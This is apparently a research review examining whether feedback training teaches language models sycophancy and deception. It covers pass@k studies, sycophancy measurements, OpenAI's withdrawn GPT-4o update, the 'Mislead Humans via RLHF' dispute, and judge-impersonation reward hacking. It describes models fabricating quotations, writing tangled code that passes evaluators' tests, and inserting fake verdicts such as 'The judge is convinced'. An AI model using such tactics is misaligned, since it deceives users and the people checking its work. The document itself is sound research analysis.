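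In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. The trained model was more reliable on problems that the base model could sometimes solve, but it solved fewer problems overall when given 256 attempts at each. On the training problems, its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On separate test problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

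The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, which it got right in fewer than 5% of tries. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning, so the model was not simply guessing. The drift penalty can't explain the narrowing either, because these runs had none. When the team added a small penalty in another run, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower.

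Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem, usually with thousands of tries. One version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On a difficult graph-coloring task, training raised success in a single try from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 tries. On a few other tasks, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of tries tested, so training did expand what the model could solve there.

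A model may still be able to complete a solution it has stopped producing. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mainly made models less likely to begin alternative solutions, and that they were no worse at finishing those solutions when researchers supplied the opening. By analogy, a chatbot that never starts a particular manipulative exchange in testing might still carry it through if a user started it.

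The best evidence for expansion comes from agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. In the harder questions, the model needed the result of one search to know what to look for next, such as finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, including five that the base model missed. The trained model missed one that the base model solved. The two models were about level on a single try, and the gap grew with more tries, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. On mathematics problems without the search tool, both models solved 84 of 100.

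Zhai and colleagues describe this as a genuine expansion of what the agent can do. But five questions and 64 tries are both small numbers. A base model that could answer a question once in 200 tries would fail all 64 about 73% of the time. The researchers also attribute the gain to reweighting: training favored the base model's existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, and mainly improved how the agent used what it had found. The trained agent could do more within 64 tries, but it doesn't seem to have invented a new way of searching.

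Adding new information to training has a larger effect. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a few worked solutions from a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Before claiming that a model discovered a tactic through reward, researchers therefore have to check whether it learned the tactic from something else in its training, such as another model's examples.

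Experiments on combining skills also give mixed results, though reinforcement learning does better here. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved larger games and produced solutions with structures that had not occurred in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems so that the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%.

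By contrast, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often failed to combine skills they had learned separately. Training improved performance on the individual skills, but not on problems that required both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different kind of strategy from those in training. So reinforcement learning seems quite able to recombine skills, at least related ones, but there is much less evidence that it produces new strategies. The models in the main pass@k comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and much longer training on larger models could give a different result.

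These experiments tested reasoning and search, not influence, and most used a program to check for a correct answer. A reward model trained on human approval gives every reply a graded score, so a slightly more manipulative reply can score slightly higher, and small steps toward an unusual tactic could accumulate more easily than in mathematics. But ordinary flattery and reassurance get approval from the start of training. A policy that already scores well with familiar tactics has less to gain from unfamiliar ones, and it will produce them less often as the familiar tactics make up more of its replies.

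## Sycophancy: agreement that raters and users reward

Sycophancy is a natural place to look for the effects of feedback training, because agreement is easy to produce and most people like being agreed with. Researchers have also measured it at several stages of training, so we can compare how common it is before and after feedback.

### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A sycophantic model agrees, though it answers "Canberra" when the user has expressed no view. A model that replies "Many people think so, but it's Canberra" is being courteous, and agreeing with a user who named Canberra would be honest. A model that names Sydney even when asked neutrally is wrong, but not sycophantic. Tests of factual sycophancy therefore usually ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction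 by counting agreement with a false view but excluding mistakes the model would have made anyway.

The comparison isn't perfect, because another person's opinion can be evidence. If a doctor thinks the answer is B, it is reasonable to move some way toward B. Advice is harder to judge, since there may be no fact to check. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct or resist. Their grader, a language model, first checks whether the user's claim was valid. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Other tests count any reply that comforts the user, so they also measure courtesy.

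### Early measurements

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, showed models a short biography of a user with clear views, then asked a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half the time. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the large pre-trained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased the agreement nor removed it. Wei and colleagues (2023) also found sycophancy in the larger pre-trained versions of PaLM, a Google model, but the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of the original tests on OpenAI's pre-trained models and found little or none.

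Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, moved from multiple-choice opinions to ordinary requests. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways:

- **Biased feedback:** The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- **Giving way:** When the user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
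- **Biased answers:** A wrong suggestion from a user who was "really not sure" reduced accuracy by up to 27%.
- **Repeated mistakes:** When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with it, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of rater judgments from Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and raters also favored truthful responses.

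The team then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the model's bias toward agreement, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections included no explanation. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Paid raters also tended to prefer corrections with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of them probably chose sycophantic replies because they believed them, rather than because they liked being agreed with.

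Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a mistaken attribution. But reinforcement learning against the same reward model made it more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes. The assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed.

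### Which stage of training produces it

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through every stage of their training. They used three tests: a new run of the Perez test, one in which the user disputes a correct answer, and one on personal advice. The table gives the three models' average sycophancy score, in percent.

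| Test | Raw pre-trained model | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion (50 is neutral) | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, the stage that uses comparisons between answers. That stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came in the last stage of OLMo 3's training, which is built around rewards that a program can check. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that human approval causes sycophancy.

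In the advice test, comfort and indirectness rose sharply once the models had learned from demonstrations, but those can be good manners rather than sycophancy. Accepting the user's premise is closer to sycophancy, and it was already common in the pre-trained models.

Human approval may also have had an influence through the demonstrations, because other language models wrote many of them, and those models had already been through feedback training. A model can therefore pick up habits that raters rewarded in a different model before anyone rates its own output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence.

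Yao and colleagues separate two behaviors that other studies tend to combine. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from pre-trained models to released ones. In some trials they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Every pre-trained model shifted toward the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Later training changed the size of these shifts but not which sources caused larger ones.

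In other trials, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then objected: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped them more often, regardless of how certain it had been. When the objection named a different answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. A person who treated the objection as evidence would need more evidence to abandon a firm belief than a loose one, so the researchers call this behavior compliance.

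This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where the pre-trained models gave way most often. Both teams tested the same pre-trained model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which abandoned 59% of its correct answers in the test by Yang and colleagues. In that test, a simulated user escalated from a simple objection to arguments and citations, and the model replied in free text. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read the model's probabilities for the lettered options. A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, so a well-argued rebuttal may lead it to write a concession where a bare "Are you sure?" does not.

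Released models now vary widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 3,298 messages designed to draw out sycophancy. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Adding a paragraph about the user right before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, while a paragraph about somebody else made little difference.

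### How raters' bias enters the reward

Raters favor agreement less strongly than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries.

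Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether feedback rewards sycophancy seems to depend a good deal on who gives it and what they were asked to judge.

Shapira and colleagues show how such preferences turn into reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, pair the answers that agree with the answers that correct, and let P be the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in a pair. Their measure of rater bias is

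B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where the average gives more weight to answers that the base model produces more often. Under the formula that links scores to choices, log(P / (1 − P)) is the difference between the two answers' rewards. If the raters' choices fit that formula, B therefore equals the reward gap:

reward gap = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

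When the gap is positive, a small amount of optimization makes agreement with the false belief more common.

Because B averages logarithms, agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. The log odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the fawning ones, so B is about −0.1, and gentle training would reduce sycophancy. If the raters' choices don't fit the formula, B and the gap can have opposite signs, although a large enough B still guarantees a positive gap.

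Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have a stronger effect when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. If so, that would be a reason to have different people do the two jobs.

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the tests by Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored the answers with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could come from the reward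 models giving higher scores to an encouraging tone.

They then sampled answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version of the model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training. Still, the reward was higher for correction on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts and on the raters.

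Automated judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 admirable values. They had picked values that were likely to lead an automated judge to favor sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness, for example, rewarded replies that "validate their views." After 1,000 steps of training on such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The behavior was already common early in training, and the difference grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10.

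### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In a longer account published on May 2, OpenAI said the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Besides the new reward from users' ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, the update included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad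 effect.

Several checks missed the problem. The model generally did well on the standard tests of its behavior, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though others were more concerned about its tone and style. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave that more weight than the testers' doubts. But the update had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased users but served them badly.

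The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### When a model's own answers skew the comparisons

Raters can teach a model a habit they don't like. A comparison records which answer won but not why, and the answers usually come from the model being trained. If the model's better answers happen to share an irrelevant feature, raters will keep favoring that feature when they pick the better answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) gave this effect its name, though the model doesn't need to intend it.

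Researchers built a model that had this problem. When a prompt contained "can you," the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, with roughly equal probability. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time.

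Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. The result was the same whether the researchers used a reward model or adjusted the policy directly on the comparisons. Choosing the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method amplified nine other biases the researchers had planted, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a concern for self-preservation. When they made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias did not grow.

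The effect can spread to other models. Hahm and colleagues used the skewed comparisons to train reward models for two models without the built-in link. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The defenses they tried worked poorly. Two specialized reward models held the bias to 59% and 67% but lost much of the improvement in quality. Unbiased reward models from outside the experiment also scored the biased answers higher, because those answers were in fact better.

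The experiment did not include sycophancy, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training, but it easily could. If a model writes warm, detailed answers when it agrees and stiff, short ones when it corrects, raters who care only about quality will teach it to agree. This may partly explain the 95% preference for sycophantic replies over bare corrections that Sharma and colleagues reported. A rater's choice is therefore weak evidence that the rater prefers agreement, unless the competing answers are equally well written.

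### Is any of it new?

The base model's rate of sycophancy and the judges' preferences largely explain most sycophancy. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, preference training started from a base model that had learned from demonstrations. That base model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training.

Where agreement starts out less common, the raters' preference could still explain a large increase. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a reward advantage of about 0.36. At an optimization strength of 10, that would raise agreement from 10% to about 80% of replies. This assumes that the reply won because it was more agreeable and that nothing else in the reward counted against agreement. Real training also rewards accuracy, which may be why preference training added so little agreement in practice.

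Dropping a correct answer after a bare objection is the best candidate for an exception, since Yao and colleagues found this largely absent from pre-trained models. But the versions trained only on demonstrations did it too, so the model did not need feedback of its own to learn it. Llama 3.1 also gave way in most cases when the user argued harder, so conceding a correct answer was well within its accessible support. Later training seems to have made the model concede to much weaker objections, which is amplification or at most recombination.

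Agreement that depends on the user's profile is harder to classify. A model that agrees more readily with someone it has information about is doing something close to targeting, but people have always adjusted what they say to their listeners. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only released models, so their results can't show whether feedback training produced the adjustment.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. Giving the prediction more weight in training increased hearts by 28% in a live test, but too much optimization led the chat model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

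The model's goodbyes gamed feedback without endorsing anything the user believed. Both the affectionate farewell and the urge to return it, which the tactic exploits, are human. The trigger is unusual, because people say goodbye when they are leaving, whereas the model had learned to say it because farewells scored well. If the starting model rarely or never ended its replies this way, training applied a familiar courtesy to a new occasion. If it sometimes did, training only made the habit more common.

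## Do models learn to mislead the people who check their answers?

A sycophantic model agrees with the user's opinion. Someone checking whether an answer is correct may have no opinion to agree with, so a model that can't do the task has to win approval by making wrong answers look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training teaches models to do this. They measured how often people accepted models' wrong answers before and after the training. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even at the time. Other researchers later found that the training setup had withheld information the models needed, and when they corrected one of the experiments, accuracy rose sharply.

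### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, the model answered questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is usually a word or part of one). For each question, it had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The base model was a version of Llama 2 that had already learned from 531 demonstrations.

The second task was to write Python programs. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Here the base model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2,148 reference solutions.

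Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of reading task, and the other from 38,716 general comparisons by voters in Chatbot Arena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of its problem's tests. This rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated less well with the verdicts (0.49), so people were in effect already judging programs by easy tests.

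For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork as the final judges. Most were teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For programming, the judges were 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The team had already turned away applicants who checked carelessly or agreed blindly with the model, and it paid more for correct verdicts. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they never judged the same question twice.

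### More approval without more correct answers

Evaluators rated their confidence that each answer was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their answers in all three settings, but hardly any more of the answers were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
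|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The last column covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong (about 100 in each setting), so it compares mistakes on the same questions.

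Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible people do not explain the results. The programming result is the least certain, since it comes from 10 people and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the base model's (558 seconds against 540).

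As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for the reading task and the full set of tests for programming. Evaluators judged these models' answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Because this reward ignored the quality of the reading model's arguments, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

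So reinforcement learning alone does not make mistakes this convincing, and the choice of reward matters. But the control can't show whether the original rewards inherited human biases or lacked the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, because an answer key has neither problem.

### The tactics before and after training

On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence. The base model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, while the trained model's looked like real support. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Both versions also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and evaluators found the trained model's selections more persuasive.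 Looking up these quotations did not help evaluators, because the words were in the passage.

The trained model's arguments were also more coherent. The base model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model kept to its choice. The trained model's logical errors were also harder to spot. Asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, the base model described hybrids as a mix of two kinds of open access, and an evaluator noticed that this did not state a difference. The trained model gave a chain of reasons in which only the last step did not follow, and the evaluator found it reasonable.

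In programming, evaluators typically wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them, while the base model's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more tangled chains of loops and conditions. In one case, the evaluator quickly found the error in the base model's program because it was in a clearly separated function. The trained model's program for the same problem passed every test the evaluator wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the base model's program.

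The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The base model's program read the entry two places back in the queue without checking that it existed, and the evaluator spotted this at once. The trained model's program included the check and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, although it was wrong for other reasons.

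A model could do all this without any internal sign that its answer is false. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the feedback-trained model. They conclude that unintended misleading behavior may differ from behavior that researchers plant. Another possibility is that the model had learned to write programs that pass easy tests and had no representation of whether they were correct.

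### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in December 2025 and also in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They had planned to build on the study, but when they ran its code for the reading task, the trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. Even the released base model chose B for 88.5% of questions.

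Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which cut each passage to at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. To estimate how many questions this affected, they showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each passage and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage was insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

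The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could not distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented one. In most cases the policy could only guess an answer and then write the kind of argument the reward model scored highly, so we would expect it to learn to bluff.

The code for the programming task had a milder version of this flaw. It cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Longer programs were cut off and failed, which may have favored dense code.

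Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. Next, they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Llama 2 cannot process more than 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy give its reasoning before its answer and rewrote the instructions for both models. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

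Besides restoring the missing text, the new instructions told the policy that a fact-checker would label each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust the unverified ones. Inventing a quotation was therefore much less likely to work than before, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the judge better tools.

A further run kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain required the full passage. But unlike in the original setup, accuracy did not fall as reward rose. The missing information therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, although Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that it does. Either the newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. As they point out, the original result is fragile in either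 case.

The re-examination was also limited to one of the three settings, partly because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. The team did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they can't say whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were harder to catch. Accuracy alone wouldn't show this, since a model can become both more accurate overall and more convincing when it is wrong.

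Suppose evaluators accepted wrong answers at the rates in the original study, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. The base model in the rerun was wrong on 51% of questions, so evaluators would accept a wrong answer on about 24% of all questions. The trained model was wrong on 28%, so they would accept a wrong answer on about 20%. After training, they would be misled slightly less often but would catch a much smaller share of the model's mistakes.

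### The dispute over realism

The original team defended its study in a written reply. It said that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents, although the leading laboratories probably can. It said it had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and had never prompted the model to deceive, shown it examples of deception or deliberately rewarded deception. It argued that a flawed reward is a normal part of such an experiment and does not make the resulting deception intentional, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

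The team is right that nobody instructed the model to mislead people, but its defense of the setup as realistic is weaker. The human evaluators had the passage for three minutes, while the reward model never had it. Chandna and colleagues note that earlier studies that withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as verified quotations or a second debater arguing the other side. They add that the original paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the missing passage, and presented its method as standard. A company might well shorten documents to save money, but most engineers would call it a bug if the model lacked the information needed for seven out of eight questions.

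People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and that measurement still stands. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary feedback training on competent models has this effect, at least for the reading task. Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible. They said less about programming, but they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect there.

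### Later experiments

Several later experiments help with the dispute, although they use different tasks and mostly train against simulated judges. One objection to the original study is that the policy didn't have the right answer, but in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) it usually did. The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features. The customer, played by a larger Llama model, could see at most the price. When the simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the value of the purchases fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing.

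The training also included a counterpart to the correctness control. When the simulated customer learned whether the product met its needs before giving feedback, the value of the purchases rose.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same team counted the assistants' false claims. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the version based on Llama 3 claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When the table left the feature unspecified, the figures were 20.9% and 84.5%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same features suggested that it had not become confused about the facts. A model can therefore learn from feedback to make false claims even when it has the correct information.

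This looks like straightforward amplification. The odds of a false claim about a missing feature rose by a factor of about 16. Under the formula for ideal training, that requires β times the reward advantage to be only 2.8. Fabrication rose similarly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, where the model was rewarded for changing a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, the number of invented claims per game rose from about one to more than six. The trained model used false information in nearly all games against stubborn listeners and in 73% against neutral ones, so how widely training spread the tactic depended on the audience.

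A model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls even when the judge has the information it needs. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The judge saw the whole problem and could solve about two-thirds of such problems by itself. Accuracy peaked at about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising.

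The model learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all solutions by 60%. With a weaker judge, one such comment was "The judge is convinced."

Writing the verdict for the judge is an unusual tactic, but people have long forged signatures and stamps of approval. We also can't say that training did more than amplify the tactic without knowing how often the starting model used it. And the tactic probably would not influence a person, who knows whether they are convinced. When the researchers also trained the same model to criticize its solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the impersonation did not persist. But the model developed other tactics as a critic, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations from the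 solutions it was attacking.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse on reasoning problems, in which a model learned to get wrong solutions past an automated evaluator. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. If the same holds for human feedback, occasional expert checks might be enough to prevent much of the harm, though people may be harder to correct than this evaluator was.

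### Are any of the tactics new?

The tactics in the reading task look like refinements of what the base model already did. The base model invented evidence, quoted selectively and argued for wrong answers, but not very well. It may have learned to do this directly from people, since its demonstrations came from a study of debate, in which somebody has to defend the wrong option. Wen and colleagues also did not search large samples of the base model's arguments for the most convincing ones. A thousand attempts at the same question might well include a fabrication as good as the trained model's, and training with a reward model that scores plausible arguments highly would make such attempts more common.

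The programs are a better candidate for something new, because wrong programs from the base model rarely got past an evaluator's tests. But the researchers rewarded the model for passing easy tests, and they chose that reward after watching how evaluators work, so the model did not have to discover for itself how people check programs. The reward also explains the decline in obvious mistakes, since a program that crashes on an easy test gets no reward. That decline is a real improvement, even though it removes a useful warning sign for evaluators.

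The researchers did not plan for the unreadable code. Human programmers also write code that nobody else can follow, sometimes on purpose, so neither unreadable code nor the weakness it exploits is new. Writing unreadable code that passes easy tests could be recombination if the base model rarely did both. The 384-token limit may have contributed, because leaving out helper functions is one way to shorten a program. The code may also be hard to read because the model added special cases until the easy tests passed. Measuring the readability of programs from the model trained on all the tests would help separate these explanations, if that model had the same token limit.

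Whatever led the model to write tangled code, it can't have been that such code confuses people. The reward came from running the programs, so a clear program and a tangled one with the same output scored the same. If the reward had come from human judgments, the model could have learned to write tangled code because it got past reviewers.

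## Deception and targeting learned from simulated users

People who ask a chatbot for advice reveal a good deal about themselves, unlike a reviewer who checks a program. Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns from users' feedback when some users reward harmful replies. They had another language model play the users, which made the experiment cheap and kept real people out of danger, but also limits what we can conclude about new tactics.

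### Four settings and a simulated user

The base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. It talked with simulated users in four settings:

- **Therapy:** A user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking, theft or violence and feels tempted to give in to it.
- **Booking:** A user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking program always returns an error, which the user can't see.
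- **Advice:** An undecided user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting their medication, then makes a choice and reports back.
- **Politics:** A user with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asks a politically charged question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings, so the model never saw the same one twice. The model wrote one reply in the therapy and politics settings and two replies in the other two settings.

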